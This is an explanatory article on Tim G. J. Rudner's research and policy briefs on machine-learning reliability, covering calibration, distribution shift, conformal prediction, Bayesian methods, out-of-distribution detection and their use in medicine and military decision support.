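# Tim G. J. Rudner on reliability research and AI safety

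## What Rudner says about reliability and safety

Tim G. J. Rudner is a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto. Much of his technical work is on how to build neural networks (the statistical models behind most current AI) that keep working when conditions change and indicate when an answer is likely to be wrong. He also writes for policymakers as a fellow of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which lists his interests as probabilistic machine learning, AI safety and AI governance.

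"AI safety" covers problems as different as a system pursuing the wrong goal and a system failing in conditions its builders never tested. Rudner starts from the second problem. In his work, a reliable system functions as intended across the conditions in which people use it and gives a warning when it is likely to fail. Researchers call the methods for producing this warning uncertainty quantification. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) describe the aim as models that "know what they don't know." Helen Toner, his co-author on most of his policy writing, was CSET's director of strategy at the time.

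### Calibration and distribution shift

Rudner and Toner use an eye scan to explain what makes a good warning. A model examines an image of a patient's retina and gives a percentage chance of disease. If the model is calibrated, half of the images it scores at 50% show a diseased eye, as do eight in ten of those it scores at 80%. The percentage is useful because a yes-or-no label leaves out information. A doctor would probably order different tests for a patient at 30% than for one at 0.1%, though the model would label neither as diseased.

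An invented batch of 100 scans shows how researchers put a number on calibration. Here the percentage is the model's confidence that its own label, diseased or healthy, is correct. On 60 scans the model reports 90% confidence and gets 48 right. That is 80%, so confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10. On the remaining 40 scans it reports 60% and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%, so the gap is zero. Weighting each gap by its share of the scans gives

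0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06

This weighted average is the expected calibration error, and a perfect score is zero. All of the 0.06 error comes from the scans that a doctor would be least inclined to check again, so it is more serious than it looks. Twelve of those 60 labels are wrong, twice the six that the stated confidence implied.

A calibrated model also needs some ability to separate hard cases from easy ones. The model in the example labeled 72 of the 100 scans correctly. If it had reported 72% confidence on every scan, its calibration error would have been zero, but the scores would not have helped the doctor decide which patients to re-examine. Rudner and Toner likewise want a model that can indicate when its predictions are more likely to be incorrect, and that does so neither too often nor too rarely.

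All of this assumes that the scans in the clinic resemble the scans in the training data. When they do not, the mismatch is called distribution shift. Rudner and Toner's example is a self-driving car that learned to drive on data from San Francisco, where snow is unlikely, and then has to drive in Boston in winter. The problem is fairly manageable if the engineers know the car will be used in Boston, because they can plan for snow, but it is harder to manage when nobody anticipated the change.

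The car is more likely to fail in the snow, and its confidence estimates may also be wrong there. A laboratory can measure calibration only on the data it has, with no guarantee that the result will hold on meaningfully different data, so warnings are least dependable when they are needed. Rudner and Toner call the problem of keeping warnings reliable on new data "uncertainty generalization," and they rank it among the most important and least explored areas of machine learning.

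### The argument of 2021

Rudner's case for treating reliability as a safety problem goes back to the overview he wrote with Toner in 2021, the first of five briefs in a CSET series. They argue that engineers who build aircraft and cars can use control theory, the mathematics of keeping a physical system in a desired state, to validate a design and guarantee an extremely low chance of failure. Nobody can yet do the same for modern machine learning, so many developers cannot deploy a learned system without some risk that it will fail in a situation no one foresaw. As more people use such systems, especially where safety and security are critical, those failures can do more harm.

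Rudner and Toner base this argument on the lack of guarantees for learned systems, and they don't estimate how often those systems fail. They don't need an estimate, because a good track record covers only situations that have already come up, and even a system that has never failed could fail in an unfamiliar one. But the argument supports caution about deployment more directly than it supports any program of research, since reliability research will make systems safer only if it produces useful results. Rudner and Toner make their strongest demand for reliability in the companion CSET brief on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They write that to avoid significant harm, machine learning systems "will need to be much more reliable than they currently are."

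The overview sorts the problems of AI safety into robustness, assurance and specification. A robust system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. Assurance means that human operators can easily analyze and understand the system. Specification concerns whether the system's behavior matches the designer's intentions, which are often hard to state precisely. CSET's later brief on specification uses a CAPTCHA test as the easy case, because a designer can say exactly what it means to pick the tiles containing a traffic light. No such description is available for many other tasks.

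These categories almost certainly come from DeepMind. In September 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues on its safety team published a post that divided AI safety under the same three headings and explained robustness in nearly the same words. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a 2022 CSET brief by Toner and a different co-author, provides indirect evidence of the connection. It used a related division into robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which it credited to the DeepMind post and to a list of research topics from the funder Open Philanthropy.

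The scheme helps show the scope of reliability. Rudner and Toner do not place uncertainty quantification under any single heading. It seems to serve robustness, since a warning matters most in unfamiliar settings, and also assurance, since a person has to read and understand the warning. It does much less for specification, because a system can be dependable and report its error rate accurately while carrying out a badly chosen instruction.

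### Bold about the problem, careful about the cure

By 2024 Rudner and Toner had proposed a partial remedy. They open the uncertainty brief with an early ChatGPT conversation in which the chatbot named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, changed its answer to the sailfish, and then went back to the falcon. They suggest that a chatbot could show a confidence score beside each answer, and that a self-driving car could sound an alarm in a situation it cannot handle. Such systems would then be useful where they perform well and "harmless" where they do not.

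"Harmless" is the strongest claim in the brief, and a good model isn't enough to justify it. The warning also has to come in the right cases, and someone has to be able to act on it in time, which would be hard for a passenger on an icy road.

Rudner and Toner are much more guarded about the methods, which fall into four families: deterministic methods, ensembles, conformal prediction and Bayesian inference. None is a "silver bullet." They often serve as "add-ons" to standard training and provide an extra layer of safety. Designers still have to allow for a model that is highly confident and wrong, and must take care that the scores do not give the people who read them false confidence. Rudner and Toner add that, because of distribution shift, researchers may never build a system that can identify its own limits with complete certainty. The one-page summary, CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Key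 Concepts in AI Safety"*, probably has the fairest short statement of the position: models are "likely to be safer if they can appropriately express uncertainty," because people would rely less on wrong outputs and AI systems would be less likely to take harmful actions in unusual circumstances.

In a video talk to a workshop in Oxford, Rudner described well-calibrated uncertainty estimates as a potential "fail-safe mechanism" against hallucinations, the false statements that large language models produce in fluent, confident prose. He also said that existing methods largely fail to provide reliable estimates in practice, and that progress is difficult to measure because results are so hard to compare across methods.

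That can be consistent with the 2024 brief, in which he and Toner wrote that purpose-built methods do improve uncertainty estimates in most settings, because an estimate can improve without becoming reliable. Most of the earlier successes also came from image classification and simple tables of data. Language is harder, partly because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" both name the capital of France, but a model has to predict different words for each, so its uncertainty about the wording gets mixed up with its uncertainty about the fact. In engineering, a fail-safe device leaves a system in a safe state when something breaks. A confidence score that can fail along with the model does not yet do that, so "fail-safe" is best read as a description of the goal.

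Rudner's other recurring talk is *Data-Driven Priors for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, which he also gave in New York at the Simons Foundation's *Machine Learning at the Flatiron Institute Seminar*. In the abstract, he warns that even state-of-the-art models that do well in controlled environments "can fail catastrophically" in unexpected conditions, and that the harm can be severe in fields such as healthcare. His remedy is a prior, a probability distribution that specifies before training which settings of the network are plausible. He builds the prior from data about the field in question, then adds a term to the training objective that pulls the network toward it. Developers can use this term in place of the ones they already have, whatever the size of the network. He says the method improves uncertainty estimates and accuracy across different groups "for selected application domains,"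 so the evidence for it is narrower than his warning, which covers machine learning in general.

### Advice to military commanders

Rudner and Toner's 2021 overview did not cover how to train the people who operate AI systems. They took up that question four years later in CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, written with Emelia Probasco and Matthew Burtell. The report covers decision support systems, software that pulls together battlefield data for a commander and may also suggest plans or predict what will happen. With four authors, it is impossible to say which lines are Rudner's, but the central warning is familiar from his earlier work, that these systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference version, cites Rudner and Toner's safety briefs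 for that point.

They give an example from Rudner's own research on finding flooded buildings in satellite images. A model trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks very different. They also note that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They therefore advise developers to test a system under different operational conditions and tell users where it performs badly. They say a commander should authorize it for a particular time, place and context, and should be able to withdraw it when conditions change. Their example of good practice is the US Navy's Close-in Weapon System, which can fire autonomously, though crews switch it to that setting only under strict conditions. They are especially wary of chatbots that vendors pitch as an all-purpose "battle buddy,"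 because operators can't easily tell which tasks the chatbot has been validated for.

Some uncertainty will remain however good the system is. After enough tosses, an observer can be nearly sure that a coin is fair but can still only guess the next result. The authors argue that an enemy's next move is partly unpredictable in the same way, and they disagree with a Russian text that speaks of "eliminating uncertainty." This also limits what calibration can achieve, since a forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads before every toss is perfectly calibrated but cannot predict the result of any toss.

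The next concern is data. Units with poor communications are missing from the data, one busy sensor can dominate it, and adversaries hide or deceive. Rare events such as uprisings may have a few hundred past cases at most, and for these the authors prefer traditional intelligence analysis, which can draw on a richer understanding of the context. The conference version makes a good suggestion about wording. Instead of "there is a 90% chance of an uprising," a screen could report that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90% of the cases with the same indicators. The percentage is the same, but the longer wording shows the commander what it is based on. It also prompts the commander to ask whether today's case really belongs with the earlier ones, which is a way to raise the problem of distribution shift without statistical training.

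The authors recommend that operators receive both classroom and practical training, and that anyone whose system supports lethal decisions take formal examinations. They also recommend that units undergo regular certification, appoint a responsible AI officer, and keep records of incidents and harms. Much of this is meant to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own senses contradict it.

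The authors point out that all five of the report's main recommendations concern people and organizations. Requiring a model to have calibrated confidence scores is not among them, which is notable for a group that includes Rudner and fits his description of the methods as add-ons. The authors value technical fixes but call humans "the last line of defense." Human oversight can also fail, and the conference version cites press reports that Israeli forces supervised their AI targeting tools closely before October 2023 but afterward stopped checking the results individually.

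The US military has since embraced AI decision support, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a later CSET report that Rudner did not co-author. The report describes a demonstration in which the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used one such system so that 20 people could do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. That leaves far fewer people who could notice when the system is wrong.

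## Why models misjudge their own uncertainty

### Scores that must sum to one

Most classifiers already produce something that looks like a confidence score. Rudner and Toner use the example of a zip code reader, which takes in an image of a handwritten digit and gives each of the ten possible answers a score. The network first computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, which can be of any size, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

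p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit for class k, and K is the number of classes. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the scores sum to one. This happens with any image, even a page with a squashed bug on it, so the classifier has no way to indicate that an image belongs to none of the classes.

The formula also discards information that might have helped. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. Suppose a clean "3" produces a logit of 9 for the class "3" and 4 for each of the other nine classes, which gives "3" a score of about 94%. If the squashed bug produces a logit of 1 for "3" and −4 for the rest, every logit is 8 lower, but the gap is still 5, so the score is again about 94%.

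### What training rewards

Rudner and Toner give another reason to distrust these scores. Training optimizes for accurate outputs, they argue, so there is no particular reason to think that a score of 99.9% is more reliable than one of 95%. This is too strong, and an endnote in their brief partly corrects it. Classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct label. Suppose that eight in ten scans with a certain appearance show disease. A model that gives all of them a probability p has an average loss of

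−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.8, where it is about 0.50. At p = 0.99 it rises to 0.93, because the two confident mistakes in every ten add so much to it. So with unlimited data, training pushes a model toward the true probabilities.

Real networks learn from a limited set of examples, and a large network can fit nearly all of them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, and that this confidence carries over to new images, where it is less accurate. They tracked a 110-layer network as it learned to sort small photographs into 100 categories. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its probability estimates got worse, as measured by cross-entropy. Another of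 their networks had an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) quotes this result and argues that size is only part of the explanation, since logistic regression, a much simpler model, can also be overconfident.

Newer models are often better calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, proved that a model is close to calibrated if no simple adjustment of its scores would noticeably lower its loss on new data. For example, if a model's answers at 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time, changing 70% to 60% would lower the loss, and good training should already have made that change. The older image classifiers had memorized small datasets, so a low training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. Current models learn from so much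 data that the two losses are nearly equal.

Language models provide a good test of this theory. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations on models of widely varying sizes. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly, even the smallest. Models with further training to follow instructions were often overconfident, especially when that training used rewards or human preferences. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on math problems. It made base models underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples.

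Most people use models that have had this further training, and many of these reason before they answer. So Rudner and Toner's distrust of raw scores is still reasonable for chatbots, though their explanation fits the base models poorly.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct a model's confidence scores. Developers divide every logit by a single number, chosen so that the scores fit a held-out set of examples. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective on most datasets, but they assumed that the held-out examples came from the same distribution as the test data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes a general tendency toward overconfidence on data from other distributions. The four families of methods in Rudner and Toner's brief are attempts to improve on temperature scaling.

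### Deterministic methods and ensembles

A deterministic method, in the brief's sense, trains a single network to report high uncertainty on certain inputs. Developers supply the usual labeled examples plus a second dataset of those inputs. The resulting model takes little extra computation to run and does well on inputs that resemble either dataset. But nobody can collect examples of everything a model should be uncertain about. Rudner and Toner imagine an eye-scan classifier that has learned to report high uncertainty for all the common kinds of image corruption. It may still fail at a second hospital that uses a different type of scanner.

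An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately, usually from different random starting points. Its answer is the average of the networks' predictions, and the spread among those predictions measures its uncertainty. Suppose five networks estimate the chance of disease in one scan at 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90%, and in another at 40%, 70%, 95%, 95% and 100%. The average is 80% for both scans, but the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points for the first and 23 for the second, so a doctor has more reason to check the second.

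Ensembles work when their networks agree on familiar inputs and disagree on strange ones. That disagreement isn't guaranteed, because networks that learned from similar data can all make the same mistake. The small spread in their answers then makes a wrong answer look safe. Rudner and Toner consider ensembles good enough for some uses, despite the expense of training several models, but not for cases where a user has to trust the system to detect its own failures.

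### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. It uses an already trained model and a separate set of calibration cases with known answers to produce a range or set of answers instead of a single one. In Rudner and Toner's example, the day's maximum temperature should fall within the forecast range 95% of the time.

Suppose a forecaster has 99 past days for calibration. Each day's error score is the distance between the forecast and the actual temperature, and the forecaster sorts these scores from smallest to largest. For n cases and an allowed miss rate of α, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 days and a 5% miss rate, that position is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th score is 3°F and tomorrow's forecast is 85°F,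 the range is 82°F to 88°F.

Tomorrow's error will be the hundredth score. If tomorrow is no different in kind from the other days, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the 95 smallest is 95%. If the forecasting model is bad, the ranges will be wide, but they will still contain the right answer 95% of the time.

This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the 100 days would not change the probability of seeing those data. Rudner and Toner are slightly too strict in saying that new data must come from the same process as the training data. When there is a separate calibration set, the new cases only have to match the calibration cases. A hospital could therefore take a model from elsewhere and restore the guarantee by calibrating it on enough of its own labeled scans.

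The guarantee is also only an average over all cases. If one day in ten is stormy, a method could cover 98% of calm days and just 68% of stormy ones and still reach 95% overall. That method would serve a user who cares mostly about storms poorly. Requiring 95% coverage at every possible input does not solve the problem, because without further assumptions about the data, the ranges would generally need infinite average length.

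Rudner and Toner write that the standard assumptions of conformal prediction do not hold in any of their examples of problems where models are prone to fail, and that it is often impossible to detect this. But statisticians had already found ways to relax those assumptions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) handles cases where the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between input and answer stays the same. Suppose storms make up 10% of the calibration days but 40% of the days ahead. The forecaster gives each stormy day's error a weight of 4 and each calm day's error a weight of two-thirds, then finds the threshold from the weighted errors.

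They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. They averaged the results over 5,000 random splits of the data:

| Test data and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary method | 90.2% |
| Shifted inputs, ordinary method | 82.2% |
| Shifted inputs, known weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted inputs, estimated weights | 91.0% |

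The result in the last row is encouraging because it required no labeled examples from the new conditions. A second classifier estimated the weights by learning to tell old inputs from new ones. But each measurement had only five input variables, whereas an image has many thousands, and the researchers had created the shift themselves with a simple formula. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes estimating such weights as ill-posed in high dimensions and warns that errors in them invalidate the guarantee. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) explains that problems also arise when the new data contain many examples of a kind that is rare in the old data. In response, *KMM-CP* (2026) limits its estimates to the regions where the correction is reliable, which is sensible but leaves the most unfamiliar inputs without a guarantee.

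Another approach adjusts to errors instead of using weights. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) presents a method that widens its ranges after a miss and narrows them after a success, so its coverage is right in the long run however the data change. This works well for a daily forecast, where the true answer arrives the next day. It is less useful for a car driving on ice for the first time, because the method can adjust only after an error, and coverage that is right in the long run can still be poor for a week.

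Rudner and Toner's conclusion is therefore overstated for shifts that someone can describe or measure, or that unfold while feedback is coming in. It does hold for sudden, unforeseen shifts, which worry them most.

### Bayesian networks under attack

Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over the network's parameters and updates it using the training data. The updated distribution, called the posterior, covers many possible parameter settings. The model averages its predictions over these settings and is uncertain where plausible settings disagree. In the brief, Rudner and Toner say this approach is guaranteed to represent a model's uncertainty accurately, but that the exact calculation is infeasible for neural networks. Researchers have to approximate it, and the approximations lack the guarantee.

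Even exact Bayesian inference can misjudge uncertainty, because it draws the right conclusion from its assumptions without checking whether they are true. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans from 100 patients, and the model treats every scan as independent. Exact inference will then count the evidence as if it came from 1,000 different people, so its uncertainty will be too low. A prior that gives almost no weight to the truth can cause a similar error.

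Some researchers hoped that Bayesian networks would also resist adversarial examples, in which an attacker fools the model with changes too slight to matter to a person. For an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a change η that makes the model's loss as large as possible:

maximize L(f(x + η), y), with no pixel changing by more than ε

The simplest attack calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then changes every pixel in that direction in one step. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps while keeping the total change to the image within a set limit. It seemed plausible that altered images would lie far from the training data, so a Bayesian network would at least be uncertain about them.

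Feng, Rudner and colleagues tested this hope in *Attacking Bayes* (2024). They first examined four earlier papers that reported robustness and had public code, and found that all four mistakenly applied the softmax twice, which weakened the attacks. In some of the code, numerical overflow also left the attacker without a usable gradient. After they fixed the code, one network's accuracy on handwritten digits under the stronger attack fell from the reported 97% to 2.19%. Another reported result fell from 93.8% to 0.07%.

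They then ran their own tests of four Bayesian methods on three image datasets. One method was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the "gold standard," which can get arbitrarily close to the exact posterior but is practical only for small networks. Another was function-space variational inference, which Rudner had helped to develop. All the methods were more than 92% accurate on unaltered images. Under the 40-step attack, accuracy dropped below 7% in every case, worse than random guessing among ten classes. Ordinary networks did about equally badly, so the Bayesian networks did not show their supposed advantage, but they were not shown to be worse either.

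The uncertainty estimates failed as well. In one test, half the images were clean and half altered, and the model could decline to answer when its uncertainty was high. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over different rates of refusal. A perfect detector of altered images would score about 87.5%, a random one 50%, and the worst possible one 12.5%. When the attack targeted both the label and the uncertainty, Rudner's method scored 17.5% on handwritten digits, which means it mostly rejected the clean images and kept the altered ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better, scoring 60% on digits and 41% on pictures of clothing. In another test, the team showed altered pictures of clothing to a network trained only on digits, and the network rejected the digits instead of the clothing.

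The test was demanding because these attackers had full access to the model. Random noise of similar size barely affected the same networks, so the results are weak evidence about accidental changes such as a dusty lens. The team could run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo only on a network of about 100,000 parameters, and they don't settle how it would do on larger ones. But the finding matters wherever someone has a motive to deceive the system, because an attacker can manipulate the model's uncertainty estimate along with its answer.

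### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

A network can also be confidently wrong even when no one is attacking it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covers detectors meant to flag unfamiliar inputs. Rudner is one of its seven authors, and a version appeared at the machine learning conference ICML as *Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the usual detectors measure either how unsure a classifier is about the label or how unusual the input looks in the classifier's internal representation. Neither measures the chance that the input came from a different distribution.

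A small experiment shows the problem with internal representations. The team trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. It had never needed the features that separate dogs from cats, so it represented the two almost identically. A standard detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (The score is the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one.)

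Label uncertainty is also an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. The researchers tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors based on label uncertainty accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. With a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, they accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets. They also flagged familiar photographs as unfamiliar when the photographs contained several objects, because more than one label could be correct.

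This last result is less worrying for safety than for detection. A model might well mislabel a photograph with several objects, so a warning is useful even though the image is familiar. If warnings are meant to signal likely mistakes, as they are in Rudner's policy writing, the serious failure is a confident label on an unfamiliar image.

Li and colleagues also went through the popular remedies:

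- **Training on outliers.** Teaching a network to be unsure about a second dataset improved detection on most benchmarks. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects, which a reliable model ought to handle.
- **A "none of the above" class.** The team trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other." It then recognized bottles and cans as "other," but not hamsters or mice, which were closer to the porcupines.
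- **Ensembles and Bayesian methods.** These measure doubt about which network settings are right, and that doubt shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited data it would vanish, though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In a test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew.
- **Larger models.** More data and more parameters generally helped. Even so, the largest model they tested left an error of over 5% on a hard benchmark, which no detector using its features could have removed.

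The argument about mismatched questions is convincing, but it does not show how badly detectors perform in any particular use, and benchmarks can also mislead. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which calls its findings complementary to those of Li and colleagues, found that one widely used test included a class from the training data among the supposedly unfamiliar images. Removing that class raised one detector's score from 0.326 to 0.911. Some of the poor results in this field may therefore come from faulty tests, though that would not explain the example of the dogs and cats.

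Li and colleagues recommend that developers decide whether a model should handle a change in its inputs or flag it, and that researchers work on directly estimating how likely an input is to come from a different distribution than the training data. They concede that a "none of the above" class is the most natural solution, but it needs examples that resemble the unfamiliar inputs the model will receive, and in driving those are different each time.

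Rudner and Toner had identified the same problem in their brief. Developers do not have data on everything that could count as "none of the above," so they can neither train a model to recognize all of it nor verify in advance that the model will. Driving software that passes every test its developers can think of could still misidentify an obstacle that nobody listed, and do so with 99% confidence.

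## Rudner's methods and what the experiments found

Developers who want better warnings from a model can either change how they train it or leave it unchanged and estimate its uncertainty from its answers. Rudner first worked on training methods, mostly for image classifiers, and more recently on estimating uncertainty from language models' answers.

### A prior over functions

The usual prior for a Bayesian neural network covers its parameters, but it is hard to tell what a given parameter value means for the network's behavior. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another produces the same outputs with weights of 2 and 3 as with weights of 1 and 6. A standard prior penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 13 for the first pair and 37 for the second, so it assigns a higher probability to the first pair even though the two networks behave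 identically. It also gives developers no direct way to specify that the network should be uncertain about images that look nothing like the training data.

Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, put the prior on functions instead. A function here means the network's complete behavior, the output it gives for every possible input. They look for the distribution q over networks that maximizes

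F(q) = E_q[log p(y | f(X))] − KL(q_f ‖ p_f)

The first term measures how well the networks fit the labels y of the training inputs X. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q_f, the distribution over functions that training produces, is from the prior p_f. A network therefore has to fit the data while staying close to the behavior the prior describes.

Nobody can compute the second term exactly, because there is no formula for the distribution of a neural network's outputs and there are too many possible inputs to check. To approximate the distribution, the team treats the network as linear for small changes in its parameters. If the parameters follow a bell curve with mean m and covariance S, the outputs follow one too, with mean f(X; m) and covariance J S Jᵀ, where J records how much each output changes with each parameter. The divergence between two bell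 curves is easy to calculate. To save computation, the team does the full calculation only for the last layer and draws one random sample for the earlier layers.

To deal with the number of inputs, they compare the network with the prior on a few batches of "context points" at each training step and penalize the largest divergence they find. Context points need no labels and can come from another dataset. The prior assigns them high uncertainty. For example, if the prior gives a logit a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 for one context image, the penalty is 3.3 for a confident network whose logit has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 0.18 for a network with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Training therefore makes the network uncertain about the context points, and they hope it will also be uncertain about similar inputs.

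Rudner and colleagues call their estimate of the largest divergence "crude." The linear approximation is also most accurate when the distributions are narrow, which is awkward for a prior that is supposed to be very uncertain. The practical test is whether the method works anyway. They trained networks to sort small photographs into ten classes and then showed them pictures of house numbers:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection of house numbers | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
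|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 93.2% | 0.043 | 0.947 | 78.9% |
| Function-space prior, single-color context images | 93.4% | 0.034 | 0.948 | 80.8% |
| Function-space prior, photographs as context | 93.6% | 0.026 | 0.981 | 81.2% |
| Ensemble | 95.1% | 0.019 | 0.980 | 81.2% |

With well-chosen context points, a single network detected the house numbers as well as an ensemble did, though the ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated. With plain single-color images as context, detection was no better than an ordinary network's. On pictures of clothing, the method did well with either kind of context. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.962 at detecting handwritten digits with single-color images as context and 0.998 with Japanese characters, compared with 0.870 for an ordinary network.

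Much of the benefit therefore depends on the context points, which someone has to choose. Rudner and Toner later raised much the same objection to deterministic methods. Rudner's method slightly improved accuracy on corrupted photographs, whereas the outlier training that Li and colleagues criticized reduced it. However, the corruption was mild, and tests by Feng and colleagues showed that deliberate attacks defeated the method.

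### Pretrained models and rare groups

Developers now usually start with a large model that someone else has trained on an enormous dataset and fine-tune it, training it a little further on their own examples. Rudner's later priors are designed to fit into this process.

Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, give a general recipe. Developers choose some context points and a cost that is high when the network behaves badly on them. The new prior is then

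log prior(θ) = log p(θ) − λ × (average cost on the context points) + constant

where θ stands for the network's parameters, p(θ) is an ordinary prior and λ sets how much the cost matters. Training maximizes the fit to the data plus this quantity. Developers can change the behavior they are asking for by changing the cost.

In *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors* (2025), Rudner and his co-authors use this approach to penalize confidence on inputs that differ meaningfully from the fine-tuning data. They report better calibration and better detection of unfamiliar inputs in image and language classification. They also found that the models' uncertainty was a better guide to which predictions to withhold. These results matter more today than the 2023 results on small networks because the method starts from the kind of pretrained model that developers use. The tasks were all classification,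 though, and a chatbot that writes a page of text is a harder case.

*Mind the GAP* deals with groups that are rare in the training data. In one example, a collection of celebrity portraits, blond men make up 1% of the images. A model that labels every man "not blond" is wrong about every blond man but only 1% of the portraits. Rudner and colleagues take a small set of images with group labels and give the rare groups much more weight. At the mildest setting of their formula, blond men would go from 1% of the images to about 89% of the weight in the prior. The prior penalizes the network's error after a small change to its parameters in the worst possible direction, which discourages solutions that barely work on the few examples available.

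Fine-tuning the whole network this way gave the best results to date on all three of the paper's benchmarks. Retraining only the final layer, which has a few hundred parameters, did so on two. But developers have to know in advance which groups matter and obtain labels for them, so the method helps with a shift that someone has already identified.

Rudner and a large group of coauthors make the broader case for this work in a 2024 position paper, *Bayesian Deep Learning Is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*. They argue that the field's focus on accuracy has led it to neglect uncertainty, continual learning and scientific data, and that Bayesian methods could help with all three if researchers can combine them with large pretrained models.

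### Sending uncertain scans to a doctor

A detection score is a poor measure of whether a warning would help anyone. In a clinic, the natural use of a warning is to send scans with uncertain predictions to a doctor.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 scans, and the clinic refers the 200 scans with the highest uncertainty to a doctor. If those 200 contain 70 of the errors, 30 errors remain among the other 800 scans, a rate of 3.75%. If they contain only 20, 80 errors remain and the rate stays at 10%, which is what the clinic would expect if it picked the 200 scans at random.

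In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on real scans. Diabetic retinopathy is a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They used 35,126 American scans for training and 42,670 for testing. Medical experts had graded all of them from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced). The model had to identify scans graded 2 or above, where international guidelines call for a specialist. About one scan in five was positive, and some of the labels were wrong.

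In their first test, they trained networks on scans with moderate disease at most and tested them on 3,524 severe cases. The networks performed well, and their accuracy on the remaining scans rose steadily as they referred more to a doctor. The best method was Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network several times and compares the predictions. It reached 100% accuracy on the remaining scans after referring about half. An ordinary network had to refer considerably more to reach 100%, but several Bayesian methods did worse than the ordinary network. Some networks also missed severe disease while reporting low uncertainty, so no doctor would have seen those scans.

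The second test was a shift between countries. Band and colleagues took networks trained on the American scans and tried them on 2,929 scans from India, which came from different patients and different equipment and were noticeably noisier. The table gives the error rate among the scans that the model kept, calculated from their accuracy figures:

| Method | US, none referred | US, half referred | India, none referred | India, half referred | India, 70% referred |
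|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 11.4% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 12.4% | 14.6% |
| Mean-field inference | 14.3% | 5.5% | 15.9% | 7.9% | 7.3% |
| Function-space prior | 10.2% | 3.6% | 12.4% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.1% | 2.6% | 13.2% | 11.9% | 11.8% |
| Ensemble | 9.7% | 2.8% | 12.5% | 7.6% | 9.9% |

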